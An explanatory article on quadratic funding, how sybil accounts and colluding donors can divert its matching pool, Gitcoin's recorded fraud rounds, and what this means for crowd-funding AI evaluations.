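# Fake accounts and collusion in quadratic funding, and the risk to crowd-funded AI evaluations

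## What is quadratic funding, and why use it to pay for AI evaluations?

Quadratic funding (QF) is a formula for dividing a sponsor's pool of money among projects according to the donations they receive from the public. Many small donations to a project draw far more from the pool than one large donation of the same total. QF is the main plural funding mechanism, meaning a rule that divides shared money by the breadth of each project's support as well as the amount people give. Its best-known user is Gitcoin, a grants platform for open-source software, much of it for the Ethereum blockchain.

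Because the number of donors counts for so much under QF, someone who can invent donors or organise real ones can divert money from other projects. That risk matters for any plan to let the public direct money to tests of AI systems, since AI companies have strong reasons to care which tests go ahead.

### The formula

QF is an answer to free riding, an old problem in economics. A public good, such as free software or a published medical finding, benefits many people whether or not they paid for it. Suppose 100 people would each gain five cents from one more dollar spent on such a project. The group would gain $5, but whoever gave the dollar would lose 95 cents, so nobody gives it. This leaves projects with many beneficiaries short of money.

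Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed to close the gap with a sponsor's money. Under their rule, a project that receives donations c₁, c₂, … cₙ ends up with a total of

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The donations themselves cover part of F. The sponsor's money, called the matching pool, covers the rest, and that part is the project's match. Here is what happens to $1,000 when different numbers of people give it:

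| Donors | Each gives | Project's total (F) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 10 | $100 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 100 | $10 | $100,000 | $99,000 |

In the last row, the square root of each $10 gift is about 3.16, the hundred square roots add up to about 316, and 316 squared is about 100,000. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) expands the square to show where the match comes from: each pair of donors adds twice the square root of the product of their two gifts. A hundred donors form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $20, so the match is $99,000. A lone donor forms no pair and receives no match. Since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of donors, 200 people giving $10 each would bring the project's total to $400,000.

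### Why the rule is optimal on paper

In the sense economists use here, a project has the right amount of money when the last dollar spent on it produces one dollar of total benefit across everyone it helps. In ordinary giving, donors stop far too early, because each one stops when the last dollar is worth only a dollar to that donor. If 100 people benefit equally, the next dollar would still be worth about $100 to the group.

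Under QF, an extra dollar from donor i raises the project's total by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars, or $100 for each of the hundred equal donors above. A self-interested donor therefore keeps giving until a dollar of project funding is worth only √cᵢ/(√c₁ + … + √cₙ) to that donor, or one cent in the example. Across all donors, these fractions always sum to 1, however unequal the gifts. The last dollar of funding therefore brings the group one dollar of benefit, which is the condition for efficient funding. This sum is nearly all of the proof by Buterin and colleagues.

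The result assumes that donors are separate and that each weighs only the benefit to themselves. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that it fails as soon as one donor gives any weight to another person's benefit, and that the project then gets too much money. In their example, two people gain from one project and a single person gains from another. If the single person has enough sympathetic friends who donate on that person's behalf, nearly all of a limited pool goes to the project that does less good.

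Each person must also have only one identity. Buterin and colleagues assumed that the system can tell citizens apart. Someone must pay the full match without donors factoring in what it costs them. If taxes fund the match and donors consider their share of the cost, they give less and projects are underfunded. An outside philanthropist avoids this problem, but their budget may not cover the full match.

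### How real rounds differ

No sponsor can promise to pay a sum that grows with the square of the number of donors, so Gitcoin runs rounds with a fixed matching pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000 according to Miller and colleagues. A body called the round operator vets projects by hand before admitting them, opens donations for a set period and checks the donors. It then computes each project's raw match from the formula, scales all the raw matches by the same factor so that they add up to the pool, and pays them out. Most rounds also cap the share of the pool that any one project can receive.

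Matches are scaled down sharply. Pasquini studied two Gitcoin rounds from late 2020, one lasting 19 days and the other 16, and found that in the main categories the raw matches outgrew the pool in less than four days. They typically reached 10 to 20 times the pool. If matches were divided by 20, the project with a hundred $10 donors would get $4,950 instead of $99,000. That is still almost five times what its donors gave, while the project with one $1,000 donor would still get no match.

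Once the pool is fixed, giving more to one project leaves less for the others. Faked support therefore takes money from honest entrants as well as from the sponsor.

It is less certain that a scaled-down match still divides the money well than that a full match does, which the original proof covers. Buterin and colleagues argued that scaling down leaves all widely supported projects short by about the same factor, so the division among them stays close to the best available. Pasquini found that the shortfall does differ between projects, and differs more when the pool is small relative to the raw matches or when there are many donors. Two years later, *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini 2022) described a variant that does better in theory: projects receive only their share of the pool, and the operator keeps the donations for a later round. The argument assumes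 that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and its algebra has every donor giving to every project, which real donors don't do.

In recent rounds, donations have been small compared with the matching pool. Gitcoin (2026) reports about $1.3 million in matching funds for its April 2025 round, some of which it paid out by a different method that rewards finished work, and $95,278 in donations. In a round for developer tools later that year, according to Gitcoin, 1,028 donors gave $29,739 to 55 projects, and their donations guided how a $200,000 pool was divided. Ten of the projects reached the $10,000 cap on matching funds, and together they received half the pool. At these ratios, a donation works more like a vote than a gift. Each dollar donated in the developer tools round directed nearly seven dollars of other people's money on average, which gives people a reason to fake donations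 from many accounts.

### Sybil accounts and collusion

A sybil account is one of several accounts run by a single person who poses as many people. If the lone donor with $1,000 opens 100 accounts and gives $10 from each, the donation record looks the same as that of 100 real supporters, and the formula gives the same $100,000 before scaling. The small gifts don't stand out either, because four in five donations in the first round Pasquini studied were below 10 DAI, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar. Buterin and colleagues call this fraud and consider it the more devastating threat, one that would drain the pool at once if nobody controlled it.

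Collusion is when real, distinct people coordinate their donations to draw more matching funds than they would if each decided separately. Two founders might agree to back each other's projects, or a project might pay people to donate to it.

If the round operator could verify that every account belonged to a different real person, Sybil accounts would disappear. That check would not stop collusion, because every colluding donor is a real person with a single account. The problem with collusion is the donor's reason for giving, which the operator can only infer from patterns in the donations or from evidence of a deal.

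It is also hard to say where collusion starts. Friends who use the same software, talk about it and all donate to it are behaving as a community should, but their donations may look much like those of a colluding group. Buterin and colleagues admit to "a bit of a paradox", since QF is meant to help communities act together while its proof assumes that donors do not already have strong ties.

### The case for funding AI evaluations this way

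An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare systems by score, or a trial of whether a chatbot will give dangerous instructions. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse, often by looking for inputs that cause undesirable behaviour. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes a lack of consensus on the scope of red teaming and how to assess it, and a worry that some of it is mostly for show.

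Evaluations have the economics of a public good. A regulator, a hospital and a researcher can all rely on the same sound test result without using it up, and most such users will never pay for it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a simple model in which a benchmark's producer captures only a fraction of its value to society, and so invests less in its quality than would be best for society. The model does not establish how much less. Benchmarks also need repeated funding, because each one stops distinguishing between systems once the best of them can answer nearly everything.

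Independent payers are also scarce. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report that the companies developing the most advanced models, known as labs, largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing and who pays. A sponsor's pool directed by thousands of donors would take at least some of those choices away from the labs. Other approaches could do this too, and Kalkar and colleagues prefer compulsory fees on companies, paid into a fund that the companies do not govern.

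The argument most specific to crowds is that nurses, teachers and speakers of smaller languages run into failures that a lab's staff may never think to look for. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) cites the criticism that in-house red teams favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users would name. It describes three public exercises meant to do better. One, in the autumn of 2024, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people, who tried, among other things, to make a meal-planning system give harmful food advice. In another, participants looked for bias across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region.

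These exercises are evidence that outsiders can do useful testing, but they are weaker evidence for crowd funding, because the organisers chose the scenarios and no participant had to divide money between rival tests. Crowds may also favour systems that already get the most attention. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that outside evaluators already concentrate on the most prominent systems and leave gaps elsewhere.

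Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests a related use of QF, to fund AI safety research. A government would charge AI developers fees according to the risk they create, then use the revenue to match the developers' own donations to the research. Trout notes that the scheme would need basic defences against collusion and fraud. Its donors would be a few companies that understand the research and have a direct stake in it, whereas a public round would have many donors with less knowledge and less at stake.

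### Can donors judge a test?

Most donors in a public round may be unable to tell a good evaluation from a bad one. The proof that QF is optimal assumes that each donor estimates a project's value correctly. If a thousand people overrate a badly designed test and donate to it, QF will give it too much matching money.

Esposito and Zhang give reasons to take this seriously. They argue that only a small number of experts who also understand how the best AI systems fail can write questions that still separate those systems, and that ten thousand less expert people can't replace a hundred of them. This claim is about writing tests, and choosing which test to fund is easier. But they also want live test questions kept private, because developers can train on anything published, so donors would be choosing between tests they aren't allowed to read.

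Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds at Gitcoin, and six complained that QF favoured the most popular projects. One manager said donors had no time to read all the descriptions, so they gave to names they could recall. The same manager thought the problem partly corrected itself, because projects that attracted a lot of attention and then failed to deliver lost support in later rounds. Eight interviews about software grants are limited evidence about how QF would work for AI evaluations. Still, the correction seems likely to be weaker there, because a flawed test keeps producing scores and so is harder to notice than software that stops working.

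Funding rounds also suit some kinds of evaluation better than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study centred on Africa, concludes that project-by-project money can pay for good one-off evaluations but is a poor way to sustain the permanent team, with its own computing power, needed to follow a system through successive updates.

A round operator could partly address the doubt by screening proposals for technical competence and letting donors decide which of the competent ones matter most to them. Gitcoin's manual vetting is a rough precedent. For AI evaluations, screeners would be hard to find, since most people who can do expert evaluation at scale work for the labs, as Kennedy and colleagues point out. The screeners would also settle much of the outcome before anyone donated.

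## How do fake accounts and coordinated donors profit?

Vetting controls which projects enter a round, not who donates to them. The owner of an admitted project can raise its match by adding donors, either with sybil accounts or by recruiting real people. The profit depends on the size of the matching pool, the strength of honest support and the price of an account.

### Splitting one donation

Suppose a donor divides a sum c equally over n accounts. Each account gives c/n, and the formula adds n equal square roots and squares the result:

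F = (n × √(c/n))² = n² × c/n = nc

The donor contributed c of this total, so the raw match is (n − 1)c. With one account, the match is zero. Each additional account increases it by c, even though the donor gives no more money.

The gain comes from the pairs of donors, each of which adds 2√(cᵢcⱼ) to the raw match. A new account that gives d dollars forms a pair with every donor already there, so it adds

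2√d × (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)

The existing donors in that sum can be honest. A fake account that gives $10 adds nothing to the raw match of a project with no other donors, but adds $2,000 if the project already has 100 real donors who gave $10 each. Fake accounts are therefore most valuable to projects that already have real support, where they are also harder to spot.

Economists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by posing as several people. QF fails this test when extra accounts are free. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) notes that most research on such rules assumes free identities, and studies what changes when each one has a price. The example below starts with free accounts and then adds a price.

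### An attack on a $100,000 pool

An honest project has 100 donors who give $10 each, for a raw match of $99,000. The owner of the only other project in the round donates $1,000 to their own project. The operator scales the raw matches to add up to the $100,000 pool.

| Owner's accounts | Each gives | Owner's raw match | Owner's share of the pool | Honest project's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
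| 50 | $20 | $49,000 | $33,108 | $66,892 |
| 100 | $10 | $99,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000 | $1 | $999,000 | $90,984 | $9,016 |

The owner also gets the $1,000 back, because it went to the owner's own project. Returns diminish because the pool is fixed. The first 99 extra accounts bring in $50,000, and the next 900 bring in only about $41,000 more.

Now suppose each account after the first costs money to set up. With x extra accounts, the owner's match is $100,000 × x/(x + 99), an average of $100,000/(x + 99) per extra account. This average is $1,000 with one extra account and falls as x grows, so if accounts cost more than $1,000 each, the attack loses money at any size. If they cost less, the owner profits most by adding accounts until the next one would cost more than it adds to the match.

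| Cost per extra account | Most profitable number | Match | Spent on accounts | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 896 | $90,050 | $8,960 | $81,090 |
| $100 | 216 | $68,571 | $21,600 | $46,971 |
| $500 | 42 | $29,787 | $21,000 | $8,787 |
| $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

The $1,000 limit is specific to this example. In general, the first extra account earns roughly the owner's total donation divided by the factor by which the operator scales matches down. Strong support for honest projects therefore offers some protection. If those projects had raw matches of 20 times the pool, as in some Gitcoin categories from 2020, an extra account would earn only about $50.

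The owner can offset a per-account price by donating more. If the owner in the original example donates $10,000 instead of $1,000, a second account brings in $9,174, so a price of $1,000 per account no longer stops the attack. The owner needs the cash for the length of the round, and large gifts attract attention, but the owner gets the donation back. A cap on each project's share of the pool would limit the gain more reliably.

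### What an account costs

Fake accounts are very cheap on platforms that ask only for a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what suppliers charge to verify a fake account by text message. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. Even at the Japanese price, 99 extra accounts would cost $488, against a match of $50,000.

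Those prices are for social media and commercial sites, and a funding round may require much more than a phone number. Suppliers are also unreliable. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. But even at five times the Japanese price, the attack would still be very profitable.

A funding round's operator can try to make fake accounts more expensive to use, but a percentage fee on donations doesn't do this. A 5% fee takes $50 from the owner's $1,000 whether it comes from one account or a hundred. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* (2021), written after two rounds run by the hackathon organiser DoraHacks, concludes that fees cannot stop sybil attacks. It considers making every account lock up a deposit, such as one ether, until the round ends. The total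 deposit then grows with the number of accounts, but attackers can borrow the money. At 10% annual interest, borrowing a $1,000 deposit for a two-week round costs less than $4, while an honest donor without $1,000 to spare can't take part.

Buterin and colleagues describe a minimum number of identities that a fraudster needs to make a profit, though this minimum may not hold in practice. In their example, the sponsor's budget allows a tenth of full funding. Someone who poses as 20 people and gives x dollars under each name pays 20x dollars in total and receives 0.1 × (20√x)² = 40x dollars, twice what they gave. Anyone with fewer than ten identities loses money.

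However, the calculation scales down the donations along with the match. Gitcoin passes donations on in full and scales down only the match, as does Buterin and colleagues' own limited-budget formula. Under that formula the fraudster receives 58x, and even two accounts make a profit if they are free, so the protection has to come from the price of accounts.

### Project owners who fund each other

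Even if every account belonged to a different person, two people with enough money could take half the pool. Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a forum post that proposes discounting such pairs, considers two people who each put a sum M into a fake project and split the proceeds. Their raw match is 2M, which grows with M without limit. With $50,000 each, they would draw $50,251 from the $100,000 pool, slightly more than the owner with 100 accounts would get.

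Owners of genuine projects can do something similar with smaller sums. Pasquini calls this reciprocal backing. Suppose two owners have $1,000 each and the pool is large enough to pay matches in full. If each gives everything to their own project, neither gets a match. If each instead gives $500 to each project, each project has two donors and receives $2,000, so each owner gains $1,000.

The same trade works in quadratic voting, a related rule in which the votes a person casts for an option equal the square root of what they spend on it. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines this trade for a grants programme run by Optimism, a blockchain network. Two voters who back each other's favourite projects can each raise their voting power by a factor of √2. In QF, the factor is 2 because the rule squares the sum of the square roots.

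The deal is a standard prisoner's dilemma. Each owner does better by not reciprocating, whatever the other does. An owner who accepts the partner's $500 but gives their own full $1,000 to their own project ends up with $2,914 in that project, a gain of $1,914. The partner's project receives only the partner's own $500, so the partner loses $500. In a single round between self-interested strangers, the deal should therefore collapse.

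But funding rounds repeat. Gitcoin held one every two or three months in 2020. Pasquini shows that owners can sustain the deal across rounds by threatening to stop backing anyone who cheats. On the figures above, an owner who cheats gains an extra $914 once but loses $1,000 in each later round. The threat works if, after every round, each owner thinks there is at least a 48% chance of playing another with the same partner. Owners can also easily check whether their partner paid when donations are on a public blockchain.

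Larger rings can tolerate some cheating. Pasquini considers 25 owners who agree to spread their money evenly over one another's projects. With an unlimited pool, an owner who keeps to the deal still profits even if only 20% of the donations arrive. When the operator divides matches by 20, about 60% must arrive.

Reciprocal donations are common in practice, but their motive is unclear, since developers may just be supporting tools they use. In the two Gitcoin rounds he studied, Pasquini found that about 20% of the donations project teams made to other projects were reciprocated by those projects' teams. He calls this figure a lower bound in one place, because Gitcoin's records may miss some team members, but an upper limit in another.

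Whether project owners trade donations across categories is a partial test of their motive. The main categories in these rounds had separate matching pools, so an owner seeking extra matching funds should prefer partners in another category, who don't compete for the same money. Among community projects, 71% of reciprocal donations crossed categories, compared with the 67% expected if owners ignored categories. Among applications, only 56% did, also compared with an expected 67%, and infrastructure projects showed no clear difference. This looks more like ordinary mutual support than a widespread strategy to gain matching funds, although it can't rule out deals between particular owners.

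### Why a group gains more than one rich donor

QF limits how much one wealthy donor can increase the match by giving more. Each pair of donors adds to the match in proportion to the square root of the product of their gifts. If one of the honest project's 100 donors gives $1,000 instead of $10, a hundred times as much, the part of the raw match that comes from that donor's pairs rises only tenfold, from $1,980 to $19,800.

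If all 100 donors do the same, both square roots in every pair grow tenfold, so the raw match grows a hundredfold, from $99,000 to $9.9 million. When a fixed group of donors all increase their gifts by the same factor, the raw match grows in proportion to the total given, with no diminishing returns until the project starts to exhaust the pool.

This gives a rich backer a reason to donate secretly through other people. A backer who added $99,000 in their own name would raise the honest project's raw match to about $298,000. If they instead gave each of the 100 existing donors $990 to pass on, the match would reach the full $9.9 million.

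Buterin and colleagues count proportional growth among the merits of QF, partly because it means a group can't gain by splitting a project into several with the same donors. If the donors split evenly between two projects instead, the combined funding falls by half. Jiajia, Lessa Bernardineli and Emmett (2022), in *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding*, nevertheless expect attackers to split projects, partly to avoid detection. Splitting could also bring in more money where each project's match is capped.

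### Holding a group together

Buterin and colleagues argue that large colluding groups tend to fall apart. They imagine 100 people who each give $1,000 to a project, again with funding scaled to a tenth. The project receives $1 million, which the members split equally, so each gets $10,000 and makes a $9,000 profit. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and reduces everyone's payout by only $199, so that member ends up $801 better off. If everyone reasons this way, the group raises nothing.

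That argument works against a group that shares its takings equally, but it is much weaker against what Buterin and colleagues call vertical collusion, in which someone with a stake in the result pays people to donate. The organiser can check each donation before paying, so donors can't get paid without giving.

Suppose the owner in the $100,000 example recruits 100 real people instead of opening 100 accounts, gives each $10 to donate and pays each another $100. The match is still $50,000, so the owner keeps $40,000 after paying the recruits. A project could also promise donors free tokens later, known as an airdrop, which costs little at the time. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* reports that projects promising airdrops did better in both DoraHacks and Gitcoin rounds.

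The organiser is vulnerable to exposure because, as Jiajia and colleagues note, a report from any one of the people approached is enough to reveal the scheme. If each of 100 recruits had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the scheme would have a 37% chance of staying secret. A group of friends, or people whose income depends on the organiser, would probably be less likely to report it than strangers.

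### Audits and penalties

Buterin and colleagues propose verifying identities and auditing relatively small groups that give large sums and receive a lot of funding. Because the chance of detection is low, fraudsters who are caught would pay penalties far larger than what they took, and the money would go to honest participants.

The penalties would have to be severe to deter fraud. If audits caught one attempt in ten, an owner who stood to gain $50,000 could expect $45,000 from trying. The penalty would need to exceed $450,000, on top of the lost match, to make the attempt unprofitable on average. An operator can collect that only from someone it can identify and pursue. If it knows the owner only as an online account, it can withhold the match and exclude the project, but the owner loses little more than the cost of the fake accounts.

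Auditing small groups of donors who make large gifts would probably catch the two partners who put in $50,000 each, but it would miss the 100 accounts giving $10 each.

Buterin and colleagues also discuss letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, which would turn any donor into a "vigilante enforcer" against abuse. If a project's owner had 100 fake donors, one $10 payment against the project would cut its total under the unscaled formula from $100,000 to $98,010. But someone with 100 accounts could do the same to an honest rival, and Buterin and colleagues worry about how such payments would affect unpopular speech.

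### What a study of token voting adds

The most detailed analysis of account costs concerns voting. In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) study organisations that run blockchain software and let people vote with their digital tokens. Usually each token carries one vote, which favours the rich. Under the quadratic alternative, a wallet (an account that holds tokens) casts votes equal to the square root of its balance, but a rich holder can get more votes by splitting tokens over many wallets.

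Suppose each wallet costs f in transaction fees and the attacker has a budget of a. With n wallets, each holds a/n − f after fees, and the attacker casts n√(a/n − f) votes. The best plan is to leave exactly f in each wallet, so that half the budget goes on fees. This gives

votes = a/(2√f)

Doubling the budget doubles the votes, just as it would with one vote per token. Quadrupling the fee halves the votes at every budget, but they still grow linearly with the budget. Bennett and colleagues prove that the same linear growth occurs under any rule in which votes depend only on a wallet's balance and each extra token in a wallet adds less influence than the last.

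They estimated the cost of an attack using the ten most recent completed votes, as of April 2026, at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. To match everyone who voted, an attacker would need an average of $302.6 million under one vote per token, but only about $74,900 under the quadratic rule if the tokens were split across many wallets. In a single wallet, the same $74,900 would buy 1/259 of the votes needed. These figures are hypothetical because Uniswap does not use the quadratic rule. They also assume that other voters keep their tokens in one wallet and don't respond to the attack. If more people voted to defend against it, the attack would cost more, but it would take an enormous number of them to close the 4,000-fold gap between the two rules.

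The algebra in this model also applies to QF, though the dollar figures mostly do not. An attacker's votes in the model are a sum of square roots, and QF squares the same kind of sum. Before scaling, a project's total therefore grows with the square of the attacker's budget, so doubling the budget quadruples the total. The fixed pool limits the gain, which is why profit in the $100,000 example peaks and then falls as the owner adds accounts. A round operator can also examine donations before paying out, whereas a blockchain vote may take effect automatically after a short delay.

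Flat fees have the same limits here. A fee that rose with each person's number of accounts could stop splitting, but the operator would first have to know which accounts belonged to the same person. Bennett and colleagues add that proof of identity works only if another credential costs more than the attacker expects to gain from it. A credential would have to cost more than $1,000 to deter the owner in the example, who donates $1,000, and more than $9,174 to deter an owner who donates $10,000.

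## What attacks have been recorded in real rounds?

Gitcoin counted suspected fake accounts in seven consecutive rounds between March 2021 and September 2022, and its reports are the main record of how people attack QF in practice. The first large wave of attacks came in round 9. In his review of that round, *Gitcoin Grants Round 9* (2021), Buterin wrote that more than 15% of donations were probably fraudulent. He had expected attacks from the start and was surprised only that serious attempts had taken so long.

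### The record, round by round

In the table, the sybil share is the estimated percentage of donors who were fake. Flagged accounts are those that Gitcoin's reviewers or software marked as probable sybils. The fraud tax is the amount of matching money that moves between projects when Gitcoin leaves the flagged accounts out of the calculation.

| Round | Estimated sybil share (95% interval) | Accounts flagged (share of donors) | Fraud tax (share of pool) |
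|---|---|---|---|
| 9, March 2021 | No estimate | 1,995 (about 17%) | $33,014 (6.6%) |
| 10, July 2021 | 36.2% (26.1–45.4%), biased | 1,270 (8.9%) | $14,350 (2.1%) |
| 11, September 2021 | 6.4% (3.6–9.3%) | 853 (5.3%) | $5,787 (0.6%) |
| 12, December 2021 | 16.4% (14.5–18.3%) | 8,100 (27.9%) | No figure |
| 13, March 2022 | 14.1% (12.8–15.4%) | 2,071 (11.9%) | No figure |
| 14, June 2022 | 22.1% (19.1–25.1%) | 16,073 (35.8%) | No valid figure |
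| 15, September 2022 | No estimate | 9,176 (23.1%) | $285,000 |

The sybil shares come from reviewers who judged which accounts in a sample were fake. The intervals account for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. For round 10, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 10* (Bernardineli, 2021) used only 94 judged accounts, 34 of which reviewers had marked as sybils. Gitcoin's own *Grants Round 12 Governance Brief* describes the resulting estimate as biased, so the drop to 6.4% in the next round is not evidence that attacks became rarer.

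Later samples were much larger, with reviewers judging 4,997 accounts in round 12 (Bernardineli, 2021, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*) and 6,405 in round 13 (Bernardineli, 2022, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 13*). The round 12 estimate rises from 16.4% to 26.3% if it includes accounts that Gitcoin had already "squelched" by keeping their donations but removing their effect on the match. Those accounts were already under suspicion, so the lower figure is a better guide to donors in general.

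The number of flagged accounts is harder to compare between rounds, because it also depends on how aggressive the detection was. Between rounds 13 and 14, the number flagged rose nearly eightfold, while the estimated number of sybil donors rose fourfold, from 2,453 to 9,916. In round 14, Gitcoin flagged about 1.6 times as many accounts as its human reviewers would have. The round 9 count is also uncertain, because Gitcoin later gave it as 1,486.

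### How Gitcoin computes the fraud tax

Gitcoin calculates every project's match twice, once with all accounts (aᵢ for project i) and once without the flagged ones (bᵢ). It then takes the higher of the two for each project, adds these up and subtracts the pool:

fraud tax = Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ) − matching pool

Both sets of matches add up to the same pool, so the result is the amount that shifts from some projects to others when the flagged accounts are excluded. For round 10, Bernardineli calculated a total of $714,395 against a pool of $700,000, a fraud tax of $14,395. Gitcoin (2022) reported $14,350 in its brief on that round.

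Gitcoin paid this sum in round 9. Each project received the higher of its two matches, as Gitcoin (2022) explained to the sponsors, so a $500,000 pool paid out $533,000 and Gitcoin's treasury covered the difference. Gitcoin did this because it had not had time to establish which flagged accounts were fake, and because a project that gained from fake donations had not necessarily arranged them. As a result, any project that had arranged them also kept the money. In later rounds Gitcoin squelched the flagged accounts instead.

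In the earlier $100,000 example, the owner's 99 extra accounts cut the honest project's match from $100,000 to $50,000. Taking the higher of each project's matches with and without those accounts gives $50,000 for the owner and $100,000 for the honest project. These total $150,000, which is $50,000 more than the matching pool, so the fraud tax is $50,000.

### Why many fake accounts can move little money

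Suppose instead that the fake accounts support two projects equally. Each project has its own 100 honest donors who give $10, and the same 100 fake accounts give $10 to each project. A third of the accounts and half of the donations are then fake. But both raw matches grow by the same factor, so each project still receives $50,000 and the fraud tax is zero.

This works only if the projects have similar honest support. If the second project has ten real donors instead of 100, the same fake accounts raise its match from about $900 to about $23,150, because they multiply its number of donors by eleven while only doubling the popular project's. Gitcoin suggested in its round 9 brief that a bot giving evenly to every project would not skew the match as a selective one does, which is roughly right when the projects are equally popular but can be badly wrong otherwise.

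The square root also limits what large fake donations can do. Bernardineli (2021) calculated in *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* that the flagged accounts in round 11 had donated $606,495 but moved only $5,787 of a $950,000 pool. The typical flagged donor's median gift was $1.36, so most of the money probably came from a few much larger gifts, which QF discounts heavily. The $606,495 figure is doubtful because it comes from a count that put the round's donations at $3.5 million, and Gitcoin later put them at $1.6 million. Even a much smaller figure would still be many times $5,787.

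Gitcoin also gave less weight to donations from donors who had not verified their identity. In round 14, a donation from an unverified account counted at 50% for matching, while one from a well-verified account counted at up to 150%.

The fraud tax can understate the harm because it leaves out fake accounts that escaped detection and real donors who gave because fake donations had made a project look popular. It can also overstate the harm if Gitcoin flagged real people by mistake.

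### The $879,000 figure for round 14

In Gitcoin's GR14 round, the 16,073 flagged accounts donated $879,000 out of a recorded $3.5 million. In the *GR14 Governance Brief*, Gitcoin's fraud team reported this total as "fraud tax mitigated", or 25.4%, and it has become the best-known number about fraud on the platform. The label is wrong because the figure counts donations, not matching funds that Gitcoin kept from going to the wrong projects. The actual fraud tax for that round is unknown.

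Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* later valued the same accounts' donations at only $337,143, or 19.4% of the round's total. The original figure still appears as fraud tax in *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a history that a forum member generated with an AI model from Gitcoin's posts. Someone replying to the history took the figure to mean that a quarter of the round was compromised.

Round 15's figure of $285,000 is more likely to be a true fraud tax, because it differs from the $225,380 that flagged accounts donated. Gitcoin also reported that when it squelched the accounts, 26 projects lost more than $1,000 each and 68 gained more than $1,000 each. But Gitcoin did not show how it calculated the $285,000, so that figure is less certain than those for rounds 9 to 11.

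Gitcoin interpreted this pattern as a few bad actors taking money from many projects. But the pattern would look much the same if thousands of unconnected people with fake accounts had picked the same few popular projects, whose owners might know nothing about it. Telling the two apart requires knowing why the people behind the accounts donated, which the donation totals don't show.

Round 15 is the last in this series. Gitcoin moved its rounds to new software in 2023. According to the AI-generated history, it ran round 19 later that year without squelching accounts based on private analysis. It relied instead on identity checks and a changed matching formula.

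### Owners who back their own projects

The most direct motive is to increase one's own match. In the largest case, from round 15, Gitcoin's investigators listed 33 projects as a "GO Sybil Ring", apparently short for grant owner. The projects had $250,000 in matching funds between them, or about $7,600 each. That total is nearly as much as Gitcoin moved by squelching 9,176 accounts in the same round, so excluding fraudulent projects may matter as much as catching fake donors.

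Gitcoin published these totals without the evidence behind them, so outsiders have to take the finding on trust. The fraud team had reasons to keep its methods private, and Buterin accepted that an attacker who knew how the detection worked could get around it. But he worried that secrecy would leave a closed group adjusting the results by its own judgement.

In discussing round 14, the leader of Gitcoin's fraud team noted that an ownership ring might also send some donations to projects likely to give out tokens, partly to earn the tokens and partly to hide which project it was meant to help. A fake account that supports ten projects could therefore belong to the owner of one of them.

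### Duplicate and impersonating projects

An owner can also enter the same project more than once. In round 9, one user submitted several projects under the same name, and Gitcoin's reviewers rejected them before they could receive money.

The DROPS Foundation had a better case for its two entries that round, an application called EtherDrops and a community project called DropsEarn. They competed in different categories and had similar donors. Gitcoin's formula for discounting overlapping groups of donors worked only within a category. After a public argument with the founders, Gitcoin stopped matching donations to one of the two. Nobody had shown that the donors were fake or that anyone had lied, so this was a disagreement about fair entry and shouldn't be counted as fraud.

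Impersonation is much easier to prove. In round 7, when Gitcoin did not review entries, someone entered a project under the name of Lukso, a real blockchain project. It collected donations until a member of the public reported it around round 9. Gitcoin confirmed the fraud with Lukso's project lead and disabled the entry. Two rounds later, paid reviewers were checking entries, but impersonation evidently remained common. After round 15, Gitcoin estimated that making owners verify a Twitter account would remove more than 30% of bad actors and their projects.

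### Airdrop farming

Airdrop farmers want free tokens and may have no interest in the matching pool. Small donations from many accounts give them many cheap chances to receive tokens. In round 9, Gitcoin found donors who each used many blockchain addresses, probably with a script. They seemed to be trying to get as many addresses as possible into a public data feed that earlier projects had used to decide who received tokens. Gitcoin removed their donations from the feed.

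The farmers had good reason to expect more airdrops. In February 2021 Maskbook, a blockchain project, had given tokens to everyone who had donated to it in earlier Gitcoin rounds, and it was still collecting donations in round 9. When people objected, Maskbook stopped taking matching funds. Buterin saw no wrongdoing, since nobody had promised the donors anything when they gave, but he worried that repeated airdrops would teach people to donate to whichever projects seemed likely to issue a token. A rule against such projects would not help much, because a project can keep its plans secret until the round is over.

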